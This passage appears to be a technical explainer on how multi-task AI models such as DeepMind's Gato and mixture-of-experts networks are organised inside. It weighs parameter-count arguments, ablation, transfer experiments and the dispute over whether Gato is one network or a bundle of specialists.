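# One network or many: what size and architecture reveal about how a multi-task AI model is organised inside

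## The question and the four designs it has to tell apart

A multi-task AI model is one system that does many kinds of work. DeepMind's Gato became a well-known example in 2022. *Closer to AGI?* (Loukides, 2022) listed playing a large number of games, labelling images, chatting and operating a robot among its abilities. Two very different systems could have those abilities. One is a single network that uses much of the same machinery for every task. The other is a set of narrow programs behind a classifier, which recognises the kind of request and sends it to the matching program. A person typing requests may have no way to tell the two apart.

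Developers often publish a model's parameter count and its architecture, the plan by which its parts connect, and both seem relevant to this question. A low parameter count for the amount of work done is evidence that tasks share machinery, while a high count is consistent with either shared or separate machinery. The architecture determines where the parameters are but not what they do, which depends on training.

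### Parameters, tokens and dense networks

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. In the examples below, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs are good. The parameter count is the total number of weights and biases, which reaches trillions in the largest models.

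Most systems that handle language are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes the usual design as a series of blocks, each with a self-attention module followed by a feed-forward network. Self-attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network, usually two layers of neurons, then processes each token's vector separately, and it holds a large share of the parameters. In a dense network, every token passes through every part of every block.

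### Four designs

The simplest way to cover many tasks is to keep complete models side by side and put an external router in front of them. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue for such systems. In their design, "judge" models rate what each available model does well, and a router uses the ratings to send each query to a suitable one. Each model can run without the others, and the models may come from different companies. Their total size is the sum of their parameter counts. A specialist is a model, or a part of a network, that serves one task or a narrow group of tasks.

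A mixture-of-experts network moves the choice inside. Where a dense transformer has one feed-forward network in a block, this design has many, the experts, along with a small router that learns together with them. For a token with vector x, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write the layer's output as

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts i.

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The router multiplies x by its own matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Only the few experts with the highest weights process the token. If the two chosen experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the output is 0.6 times the first expert's vector plus 0.3 times the second's.

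This happens for every token at every such layer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that two tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts. At the next such layer, a different router sends each token to experts from a different set. So nothing in the design keeps a whole task with one expert, and the name "expert" is not evidence that an expert specialises in anything.

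Such a network has two sizes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give a simplified accounting:

- total parameters = always-on parameters + N × the parameters of one expert
- active parameters = always-on parameters + K × the parameters of one expert

N is the number of experts, K is the number that the router picks for each token, and the always-on part is attention and everything else that every token passes through. In the example, N is 128 and K is 4. Each token therefore uses 3.125% of the experts but a larger fraction of the whole model, because it also uses the always-on part.

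Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from 2026, routes each token to 16 of its 896 experts. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Its successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same total. Solving the two equations with K3's figures gives roughly 3 billion parameters per expert, summed over all layers, and about 55 billion that are always active. More than half of the parameters active on any token are therefore the same whatever the task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that K3 is a collection of 896 separate small models.

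The remaining two designs are both dense and share the same diagram. In a network with internal switching, the early layers recognise the task from the input, and a different part of the network then handles each task. In a network with sharing, the same parameters do the same job in several tasks.

### How one dense network can be a classifier plus specialists

A network that applies all its parameters to every input can still be a bundle of specialists, as a short construction shows.

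Suppose the early layers have already worked out which of K tasks an input belongs to. Their output is K numbers, with gₖ equal to 1 for the recognised task and 0 for each of the others. The next layer consists of K blocks of neurons, and block k computes

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖx − B(1 − gₖ)),

where Wₖ is the block's own weight matrix and B is a large positive constant that comes off every neuron's sum. For the recognised task 1 − gₖ is zero, so the block computes ReLU(Wₖx) exactly as it would alone. Every other block loses B. If the inputs stay within some range, there is a largest value that any entry of any Wₖx can reach, and once B is at least that large, no unselected neuron can end up above zero. Every unselected block then outputs exactly zero. The final layer adds the blocks together, and the sum is the selected specialist's answer.

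These are ordinary neurons, because the extra term equals −B + Bgₖ, which is a bias of −B and a weight of B on the input gₖ.

Two tasks each take a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 10. One gives their absolute difference, and the other gives the larger number. Two neurons are enough for each task, and the answer is the sum of their outputs. With B = 20, x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3, the whole layer works out as follows.

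| Neuron | Task: difference (g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0) | Task: larger number (g₁ = 0, g₂ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference block, x₁ − x₂ | ReLU(4) = 4 | ReLU(4 − 20) = 0 |
| Difference block, x₂ − x₁ | ReLU(−4) = 0 | ReLU(−4 − 20) = 0 |
| Larger-number block, x₁ − x₂ | ReLU(4 − 20) = 0 | ReLU(4) = 4 |
| Larger-number block, x₂ | ReLU(3 − 20) = 0 | ReLU(3) = 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 7 |

All four neurons compute on every input, so the layer is dense by any definition. It is also exactly a switch between two specialists. Larger and deeper blocks work the same way, with the weights between blocks set to zero.

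The construction needs the classifier to output exactly 0 or 1. If g₁ were 0.9, each neuron in the difference block would lose 2, and the answer would be 2 instead of 4. Two more ReLU neurons can prevent this. For a raw score s, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is exactly 0 when s is below 0 and exactly 1 when s is above 1.

Both blocks in the example contain a neuron for x₁ − x₂, which is wasteful. A network could keep a single copy, leave it on for both tasks, and switch only the other two neurons. It would give the same answers with three neurons instead of four, and its diagram would still be one dense layer. Ablation, which means switching off a part to see which abilities suffer, can distinguish the two networks. In the four-neuron network, removing the difference block's copy of x₁ − x₂ changes the 4 to 0 but leaves the 7 intact. Removing the single copy from the three-neuron network changes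 both answers, the 4 to 0 and the 7 to 3.

Hand-picked weights prove only that the arrangement is possible, but training can produce something close to it. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a small dense ReLU network to judge either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob in an image, with an extra input marking the task. When they mixed the two tasks during training, 20% of the hidden neurons became selective for one task. The weights from the two task markers had moved in opposite directions, so the marker for the wrong task pushed a neuron's sum below zero, as the B term does. When they trained the same network on one task and then the other, no such neurons appeared, and the network lost the ability to do the first task. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded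 units* (2024) reports a similar contrast. A fully connected network developed task-specific gates when its second layer had a faster learning rate and a penalty on its weights, but not without the penalty.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Arguments over whether a model is "really" one network tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the weights for different tasks are in different places, which can be answered from the architecture diagram. The second is whether the tasks depend on different weights, which can only be answered by an experiment on the trained network. The third is whether learning one task helps with another, which depends on what happened during training.

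How a network's weights are divided up does not determine which of them each task depends on. The four-neuron layer above is a single dense layer, yet it contains two independent specialists. Conversely, a network can be divided into separate modules while every task needs most of them. In *EMO* (2026), Wang, Bhagia and Min trained two mixture-of-experts networks with the same architecture, data and total of 14 billion parameters. Only the training objective differed. In one network, the experts used for a document's tokens had to come from one pool shared by the whole document. For each subject, they then kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts. Scores fell by about 1 percentage point in the network with document pools and by about 10 in the ordinary one. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), an earlier experiment on small networks with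 built-in modules, found that separation in the wiring produced separation in function only when it was extreme.

A network's functional modularity is the degree to which different tasks depend on different parts of it, regardless of how its architecture is drawn. The strictest test for it is the double dissociation, a method from neuroscience, in which damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, while damage to another part does the reverse. Finding only the first result is weaker evidence, since task A might just be more fragile than task B.

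A "part" can also be a set of directions in the neurons' joint activity rather than a group of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied networks trained on 11 small cognitive tasks and compared two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with a smooth activation function, ablating the neurons that seemed most specialised gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for a better choice of neurons raised it only to 0.08. Ablating combinations of neurons, which removes directions from their joint activity, gave 0.47. The two tasks were therefore partly separable even though most neurons took part in both. An experimenter who ablates neurons one by one and finds damage to both tasks throughout the network could be wrong to conclude that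 the tasks share their machinery.

Training on one task can improve another, which is called transfer, or harm it, which is called interference. How the weights are stored does not determine either. The system in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) has one expert per subject, each with its own weights, but every subject expert starts as a copy of the same pretrained feed-forward network, so they all benefit from that earlier training. Quirke and colleagues point to interference in a large model, where repairing one subject makes others worse because the subjects use the same parameters. Such interference is evidence of shared weights, as transfer is. When training on one task neither helps nor harms another, the tasks may be separate, or they may share parts that were already good enough for both.

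### Regions of a continuum

Engineers can convert one design into another, which is a good reason not to treat the four as fundamentally different. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) splits the neurons of each dense feed-forward layer into disjoint groups and makes each group an expert, without changing the number of feed-forward parameters. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) does the reverse, selecting or averaging experts and joining their weight matrices into one dense layer. *FlexOlmo* (2025) falls between an external router and an ordinary mixture of experts, because its experts train independently on different datasets before becoming parts of one network.

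The boundary between switching and sharing is just as blurred inside dense networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses a ReLU network as four pathways, one active on every input and three dependent on context. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small dense networks on five related calculations and varied the strength of a penalty that favours fewer connections. A stronger penalty made the deeper layers much more task-specific, while the first layer stayed broadly shared.

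The designs in their pure forms still lead to different expectations. The minimum specialist size in the table is the fewest parameters a separate model would need to match the large model on one task.

| Design | Size | Transfer and interference | Ablation | Behaviour from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models with an external router | At least the sum of the minimum specialist sizes | None between models once they train apart | Removing a model ends its own tasks and leaves the others intact | Possible jumps in style, speed or knowledge between kinds of request; misrouted requests get a poor answer |
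| Mixture-of-experts network | Large total count, much smaller active count | Possible through the always-on part and through experts that several tasks use | Anything from one lost subject to some damage everywhere, depending on training | Mostly like one model, since routing changes from token to token |
| Dense network with internal switching | At least the sum of the minimum specialist sizes, plus the classifier | Little, apart from any common early layers | Double dissociation between tasks | Good on clearly marked tasks; ambiguous or mixed requests can set off the wrong specialist |
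| Dense network with sharing | Can be far below that sum, but need not be | Help or harm, sometimes both | Damage to a common part hurts several tasks | Tasks combine more easily; extra training on one can shift the others |

External routing and internal switching have nearly the same entries in the table, so evidence for specialists often won't show whether they are separate models or parts of one. A total size well below the sum of the minimum specialist sizes rules out pure switching, but a total above that sum is compatible with every design.

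### What depends on the answer

The design affects how widely the result of a safety test applies. Suppose testers establish that a system refuses harmful requests in conversation, and the same system also controls a robot. If different specialists do the two jobs, the result covers only conversation, and the testers must test the robot control separately. If the jobs share components, the result is some evidence about both, but only to the extent that the components producing the refusals are shared. Quirke and colleagues prefer specialists on safety grounds, because a narrow model has fewer kinds of input to test and can be repaired without changing the others.

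Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the answer. Loukides described a debate, set off by Gato, over whether artificial general intelligence was now just a matter of scale. If a model is a bundle of specialists, its having several hundred abilities is weak evidence about the next one, since each addition needs its own data and capacity. If its tasks share machinery, later tasks may need less additional data and capacity than earlier ones. One commenter on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a non-technical explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw Gato as an argument for a future of many AI services, as opposed to research aimed at a single monolithic general AI.

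## The dispute over Gato, one network trained on 604 tasks

DeepMind built Gato to test whether one network could learn many tasks and then pick up new ones from little extra data. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a dense transformer with 1.18 billion parameters that uses the same weights for all its tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind also trained versions with 364 million and 79 million parameters. Sceptics soon objected that Gato was a collection of narrow skills stored in one file. Both sides argued mostly from the same published experiments.

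### How Gato works

Gato can handle such different tasks because its developers converted the data from all of them into sequences of tokens. Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000. An image becomes a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel patches, and a button press becomes a whole number below 1,024. The software assigns a continuous quantity, such as the torque at a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 levels, which are numbered from 32,000 upwards so that they don't overlap with the numbers used for text.

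During training the network predicts the next token, as a language model does, but only its predictions of text and actions count toward the training loss. When Gato plays a game, it takes in the current screen, produces the tokens of an action, and then takes in the resulting screen.

Of the 604 tasks, 596 are control tasks, in which the network has to act, and they supply about 85% of the training data. The other eight are collections of text and images. The tasks are less varied than the total suggests, because 254 are levels of one 3D environment, DeepMind Lab, and another 38 use altered versions of three simulated bodies.

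Gato learned the control tasks by imitation. For most of them, Reed and colleagues first trained other agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and recorded what those agents did. They then trained Gato to reproduce the better recordings. Training one network to copy others is called distillation. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks.

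Gato receives no task label, so it has to recognise its task from the input. Because two tasks can have the same kind of screen and the same controls, a quarter of the training sequences began with a prompt, an excerpt from another episode of the same task. In tests, the researchers normally use a successful demonstration as the prompt. Recognising the task would be the first step in switching between separate internal parts, but a network that uses the same parts for every task also needs this step, because some tasks require a word and others a joint movement.

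### Held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data and measured how well a network could learn them afterwards. They fine-tuned the network on each task, which meant training it further on between one and 1,000 demonstration episodes. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save computation, and compared four starting points. The first network had already been trained, or pretrained, on all the other data, the second only on data from the new task's own domain, such as other Atari games, and the third only on text and images. The fourth started from random weights.

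| Held-out task | Pretraining on everything, compared with the same domain only | Pretraining on text and images only, compared with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Better, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab | No visible difference, as the domain alone nearly gave the maximum reward | Better |
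| Atari boxing | Both did worse than no pretraining | Worse |

Reed and colleagues suggest that text and images helped with the apple task because DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural. For boxing, they offer the opposite explanation, that its screen looks very unlike the rest of the data. Boxing was the only held-out Atari game, so we can't tell whether it is typical.

Results for block stacking were similar. In simulation, the network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. One pretrained only on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks, beat the network pretrained on all the data before any fine-tuning and again after a lot of it. Transfer within the domain could be very large, though. Gato had learned to put a red block on a blue one, and after 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time on the real robot, compared with 0.5%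 for a baseline trained from scratch on those demonstrations.

Gato's size also mattered in simulated stacking, where the larger versions generally adapted from fewer demonstrations and the 79-million-parameter version was clearly the worst.

Gato beat the average human at 23 of the 51 Atari games it was trained on, while a network of Gato's full size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. The gap could also be due to interference from the other tasks, or to too little training on Atari, since the 51 games made up only about a tenth of Gato's training sequences.

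### The folder of policies

The machine-learning researcher who blogs as nostalgebraist argued that Gato clearly compresses many trained policies (here, networks that choose actions) into one set of parameters, and clearly does nothing beyond that. Nostalgebraist likened prompting the network to choosing a file, and considered Gato no more of a generalist than a cloud storage folder containing all the original policies and a short script that picks which one to load.

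On this view, a practitioner who wanted a new skill could fine-tune the policy for the most similar task instead of using Gato. nostalgebraist accepted that training on one task helps with related ones, and expected the best training mix to lie between a single task and all tasks at once.

This claim is about what Gato is good for, and it could be true even if every weight served hundreds of tasks, as long as the sharing brought no benefit. Oliver Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's Generalisation*, guessed that the network learned its domains mostly separately, but warned that the post was deliberately playing devil's advocate. The different kinds of token and their positions would give each domain an easily recognised signature. The network would use this signature to tag the input with a domain or task, then process it according to the tag. Sourbut called the separate learning the most speculative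 part of the guess, and expected some sharing in the early layers, where good representations of images could serve many tasks.

That is internal switching. Sourbut proposed several experiments:

- Hold out more tasks, including more than one Atari game, and add some that lie well outside the training data.
- Compare Gato's parameter count and computation per step with those of the experts it copied. Sourbut expected Gato to come off badly, since earlier networks had learned single Atari games with about a million parameters.
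- Repeat the pretraining without images, and again without images or control data, to find out how much of the benefit is just better image processing.
- Train a simple classifier to name the domain or task from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output. Try it on the raw token embeddings and at various depths, and see how much of the signal one can throw away before it fails.
- Search the activations for directions that act as task tags, and for a depth at which they suddenly appear.

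The last two would test for tags, but not for whether Gato learns its domains separately, because even a network that shares everything across its tasks has to represent which task it is doing. Testing for separate learning would require ablation.

Reed and colleagues had already taken a small step towards the classifier experiment. They averaged the activations at layer 12 of 24 for episodes from 11 tasks and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Episodes of the same task clustered together, and tasks from the same domain lay close to each other. So the task is easy to identify from the activations halfway through the network, as Sourbut would expect. But the plot doesn't show which weights each task depends on.

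### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed that Gato was about what past progress would suggest. He thought significant transfer between tasks would even have been a bit surprising in such a small model trained on so few tasks. But a folder of separate policies cannot transfer anything between them, and he expected a unified network to do so eventually, as developers scaled it up and trained it for longer on more tasks. To the extent that this happened, the network would be better than the folder.

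nostalgebraist answered that almost everything improves with scale. What mattered was whether training on everything would ever beat the best alternative use of the same resources, such as a model trained only on related tasks. Kokotajlo replied that this was not the question at issue for him. The two were partly talking past each other, since a network can transfer a good deal between distant tasks and still be a poor way to spend a computing budget.

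Another commenter objected to the folder itself, because much of the data in this kind of training doesn't come from policies that anyone could load. Photographs don't come from a policy at all, and demonstrations can come from humans, from a search too slow to run in practice, or from agents that nobody kept. Some experts work only in a simulator because they rely on information that a real robot lacks. Gato's own data include cases like these. A scripted program with access to extra information produced the demonstrations for the 46 tasks of BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. For DeepMind Lab, one agent trained jointly on 18 levels supplied the data for all 254 tasks. The folder would therefore contain one file that already covered about 40% of Gato's tasks, and one would still have to ask what those tasks shared within that file.

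nostalgebraist replied that the argument was about control, and that Gato's control results improved without the other data. This is true of block stacking. It is not true of the pole or the assembly task, where pretraining on everything came out ahead of the same domain alone. The flat "no" to the second question was therefore too strong, although some of the extra help may have come from close relatives, such as the other simulated bodies. The more modest claim, that closely related tasks help most, fits nearly all of the results.

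The same results are weak evidence about how Gato is organised inside. A lack of transfer doesn't prove that Gato has separate parts, and in the apples task the score was already near its maximum, which left little room for improvement. The benefit from same-domain data is also compatible with a network that shares nothing between tasks, because a set of pure specialists would show it too if fine-tuning started from the nearest specialist.

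Pretraining on other tasks hurt Gato when it was fine-tuned on boxing. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Gato is like a folder of separate networks, because an unrelated network in the folder could not slow down one that starts from scratch. The harm shows that fine-tuning had to work with weights that other tasks had shaped, but none of the four held-out tasks directly shows whether those other tasks shared the weights among themselves.

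### Transfer in later robot and game models

Kokotajlo's prediction involves both larger models and more tasks, but later work has mostly varied the tasks and the data. The most informative experiment comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 on robot recordings and a few hours of video of people doing similar work. They then tested the robot on something shown only in the videos. For example, the robot recordings covered putting eggs into cartons, but not sorting them by colour.

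Adding the videos raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with less varied robot data in pretraining. The videos brought no benefit when the model was pretrained on none of this data or on a quarter of the combinations of scene and task, but they clearly helped when it was pretrained on three quarters or more. Adding data from other kinds of robot increased the gain further.

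Kareer and colleagues also plotted the model's activations. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot examples formed separate groups. As the pretraining became more varied, the groups increasingly overlapped. The architecture and size stayed the same, so the change from apparently separate to apparently common representations came purely from the training data. Like Gato's plot, this one shows similar activations but does not show that both kinds of example depend on the same weights. Here, though, the improved transfer also suggests that the representations are shared.

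Other projects have found gains from variety. In *OmniAct* (2026), adding robot bodies to the training set improved performance on simulated bodies that the policy had never controlled. *NitroGen* (2026) is a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its success rate on unfamiliar games was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

A folder of separately trained policies could not produce some results. After joint training on several robots, the model in *Being-H0.5* (2026) completed tasks on a robot called Adam-U for which the researchers had collected no Adam-U demonstrations, although its success rates were low. A folder would have contained no policy for those tasks on that robot.

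Distillation, the method behind Gato, can also produce transfer. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model distilled from rule-based teachers on two or three browser games. The model was then tested on two unfamiliar games. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, where the best baseline results were 19 and 12. On a measure of further progress, it was well ahead of the baselines in one game and slightly behind in the other.

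Most of this transfer is still between closely related tasks. The same survey describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. Greater variety helped in worlds related to the training data but did little in distant ones. Early in training, the models learned to handle the interface, which helped almost everywhere. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that skill with the controls seems to transfer more widely through shared parameters than knowledge of a world does. Such a network has a common layer of skill with more local knowledge on top, so it is neither a collection of separate models nor a uniform whole.

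A smaller experiment found little transfer to types of game missing from training. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trained seven 4-billion-parameter policies, one on each combination of shooting, climbing and dodging games. Policies trained without shooting games scored zero on a new shooting game, and those trained without climbing or dodging games scored close to random play on new games of those types. Adding climbing games to the training made policies worse at the dodging game, because they kept running forward and fell sooner.

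Robotics has similar limits. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviewed 232 works and found good evidence that pooling data from different robots helps those same robots. Evidence that a model can control an unfamiliar arm without new data was limited to a few systems and a few pairs of arms. The mix of data also matters. In one project, adjusting how often each dataset appeared in training improved results by over 40% compared with equal weighting.

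He and Xu also describe a failure that resembles Sourbut's tagging. When a training set combines narrow datasets that look unlike each other, policies can learn features that only identify the dataset, and then fail to learn the tasks or to generalise. Gato's data closely fit this description, but Gato learned most of its tasks, so it can't have had the problem in full.

Even successful transfer is hard to interpret. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that a gain from pooling data from different robots could come from reused movements, reused high-level behaviour, or simply more robust vision. A jointly trained model can also start out worse than specialists and overtake them after fine-tuning. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a single policy for 12 humanoid robots reached about 85% of the return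 (total reward) achieved by a specialist for each robot. After fine-tuning on each robot, it beat the specialists by about 10%.

There is much less evidence on parameter count alone. *Game2Player* (2026) reports results for two models given the same kind of training on web games. On the project's own benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter model made 28.6% progress and the 4-billion one 23.4%. On an independent set of games outside the training collection, the larger model did slightly worse, at 33.9% against 34.9%. In robotics, He and Xu cite OpenVLA, which beat a model with 55 billion parameters while using about a seventh as many.

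*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) does connect size with joint training, in networks that learn to predict what happens next in Atari games. For some games, a larger network trained on that game alone did worse because it overfitted, meaning it fitted the details of its limited data too closely. This pattern disappeared when one network trained on all the games. In a preliminary test, replacing half of one game's data with data from a second game delayed the overfitting. Variety may therefore be what makes extra parameters useful, and if so, it makes little sense to consider size separately from the range of tasks.

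Kokotajlo's prediction has come true for broader training, since transfer that was patchy in Gato is now measurable across robots and games. This transfer is mostly between related tasks, as nostalgebraist expected. Few direct comparisons have tested whether more parameters would have the same effect without more varied data, and their results conflict. The larger model did better in Gato's block-stacking tests, but not in *Game2Player*'s tests on outside games.

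## The argument from parameter count

The robot and game experiments have not settled how a model's size affects transfer. Size also supports a more direct argument, which doesn't depend on transfer. If a network consists of separate specialists, they all have to fit into its parameters.

Take a system that handles K tasks. Let s be the minimum specialist size, averaged over the tasks, and let r be the size of the router or internal classifier. If no two tasks share any parameters, the total parameter count N must satisfy

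N ≥ Ks + r.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, each needs a specialist of at least 2 million parameters, and the router needs 10 million. Separate specialists then take at least 210 million parameters in total, including the router. A network of 50 million parameters that does all 100 tasks as well as the specialists must use some of its parameters for more than one task. A network of 500 million might contain 100 separate specialists, or it might share nearly everything between tasks and leave much of its capacity unused.

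N has to be the total parameter count, even in a mixture-of-experts network, because a specialist takes up space whether or not it is active for the current token. This fits the finding in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) that total parameters predict the factual knowledge of such networks better than active parameters do.

### Small is evidence, large is not

In practice nobody knows s exactly, so it is better to put the argument in terms of probability. The evidence is that a network with N parameters does K tasks to some standard. By Bayes' rule,

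odds of sharing afterwards = odds beforehand × P(success | sharing, N) / P(success | separate, N).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Separate specialists can succeed only if they fit, so the probability in the denominator can't exceed the probability that Ks + r is at most N.

If a network has 200,000 parameters per task, an observer might give separate specialists of that size a 5% chance of being good enough, and a sharing network of the same total size a 50% chance. If the network does turn out to be good enough, the likelihood ratio is 10, so even odds become 10 to 1 in favour of sharing. If the network were 100 times larger, specialists would easily fit and both designs would probably succeed. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the observer would learn almost nothing about which design the network uses.

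A network is more likely to share parts between tasks if it is small for the work it does. A large network would be evidence for separate parts only if its developers had chosen a size just big enough to hold them. But Reed and colleagues at DeepMind chose about 1.2 billion parameters for Gato because a network of that size could still run fast enough to control a real robot.

### The lookup-table machine

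Philosophers had a version of this argument long before Gato. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each message from the other person, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and types the next line. It could pass for a human without doing anything that most people would call thinking. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself. In the terms used here, the machine has one tiny specialist for each stored conversation.

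The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that the table's size rules it out in practice. The number of sensible conversations grows exponentially with their length. If each character allowed just two sensible choices on average, a conversation of 300 characters could go in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that fits in a room and can talk for an hour must therefore produce its replies with something more compact than a table. Block's machine remains logically possible, which was all his argument needed.

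Shieber didn't need a good estimate of s, since no plausible error could close a gap that large. Gato's 604 tasks leave far less room for error. The gap widens quickly when tasks combine. A language model that handles 100 subjects in 50 languages and 20 formats covers 100,000 combinations. If each combination needed its own specialist of a million parameters, the specialists would need 100 billion parameters in total, so a model of 10 billion couldn't be organised that way. It could still have 170 separate parts, one for each subject, language and format, that pass results to each other.

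### Gato against 604 small networks

Applying the inequality to Gato requires a guess at s. The obvious candidate is DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind introduced in 2013 and enlarged in 2015. DQN learned Atari games from the screen by trial and error, with a separate copy of the same small network for each game. In *Gato’s Generalisation*, Sourbut put the 2015 version at a little over a million parameters, but counting them layer by layer gives a higher number.

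| Layer of the 2015 network | Output | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, over 4 video frames | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,192 |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,768 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,864 |
| 512 neurons | 512 | 1,605,632 |
| One output for each of up to 18 actions | 18 | 9,216 |
| Total | | 1,692,672 |

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. In the first layer it covers 8 pixels and moves 4 at a time, so it fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions across an image 84 pixels wide. Sourbut has 19, then 8 and 6 for the next two layers instead of 9 and 7. These details matter more than Sourbut expected, because the layer of 512 neurons connects to every number in the last grid and holds 95% of all the weights. A 6-by-6 grid gives a total of 1.27 million weights, and a 7-by-7 grid gives 1.69 million. Sourbut also rounded each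 layer to a power of two, which lowers the total to 1.13 million.

Gato's 1.18 billion parameters come to 1.95 million per task. If every task had its own network the size of the 2015 DQN, the 604 networks would need 1.02 billion parameters, leaving about 157 million for the classifier. They would fit, but with less room to spare than Sourbut's figure implies. Gato's size is therefore no evidence of sharing between tasks, and Sourbut rightly concluded from the comparison that with Gato "we're not looking at a small network with surprising capabilities".

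The result is different for the smaller versions. By the same calculation, the 2013 DQN had about 680,000 weights, so 604 copies would need about 411 million.

| Gato version | Parameters per task | 604 networks like the 2015 DQN | 604 networks like the 2013 DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.18 billion | 1,950,000 | Fit | Fit easily |
| 364 million | 603,000 | Need 2.8 times the space | Need 1.1 times the space |
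| 79 million | 131,000 | Need 13 times the space | Need 5 times the space |

DQN's size doesn't prove that the 79-million-parameter version must share. DQN was big enough for an Atari game, but its designers weren't looking for the smallest network that would work. An existing specialist's size is only an upper limit on the minimum, which could be much lower. Many of Gato's tasks are also simpler than Atari. A controller that takes 24 readings from a simulated body, passes them through two layers of 256 neurons and sets 6 motors has about 74,000 parameters, well below 131,000. The text and image collections strengthen the case for sharing, though, since one chat specialist could easily need more parameters than hundreds of such controllers.

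The smaller versions also did worse than the full one when Reed and colleagues trained all three on the same data. The minimum specialist size depends on the standard of performance, since a specialist can be smaller if it only has to match a mediocre player rather than a good one. If the 79-million-parameter version had matched the full Gato on every task, its size would have been fairly strong evidence for sharing. Because it scored lower, it should be compared with 604 weaker specialists, and nobody has an independent estimate of their size. Any design would do worse with fewer parameters, because specialists would each become cruder and shared machinery would serve every task less well.

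A network can also respond to a shortage of neurons by leaving some tasks unlearned. In a toy experiment, a layer of 50 neurons had to compute 100 separate functions of its inputs. When trained on ordinary squared error, the layer learned only half of the functions. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread each function over 5 to 7 neurons and computed all 100 about equally well. An average score across hundreds of tasks wouldn't show which of these had happened.

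*Reading Meeting 20220607* (2022), a set of Tsinghua University slides on Gato, reports that another DeepMind network, with 79 million parameters, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across 50 tasks. It was trained only on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. That works out to 1.58 million parameters per task, but the tasks are similar and the network may have used many of the same parameters for several of them, so dividing by 50 doesn't give the size of a specialist either.

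### How much a parameter can hold

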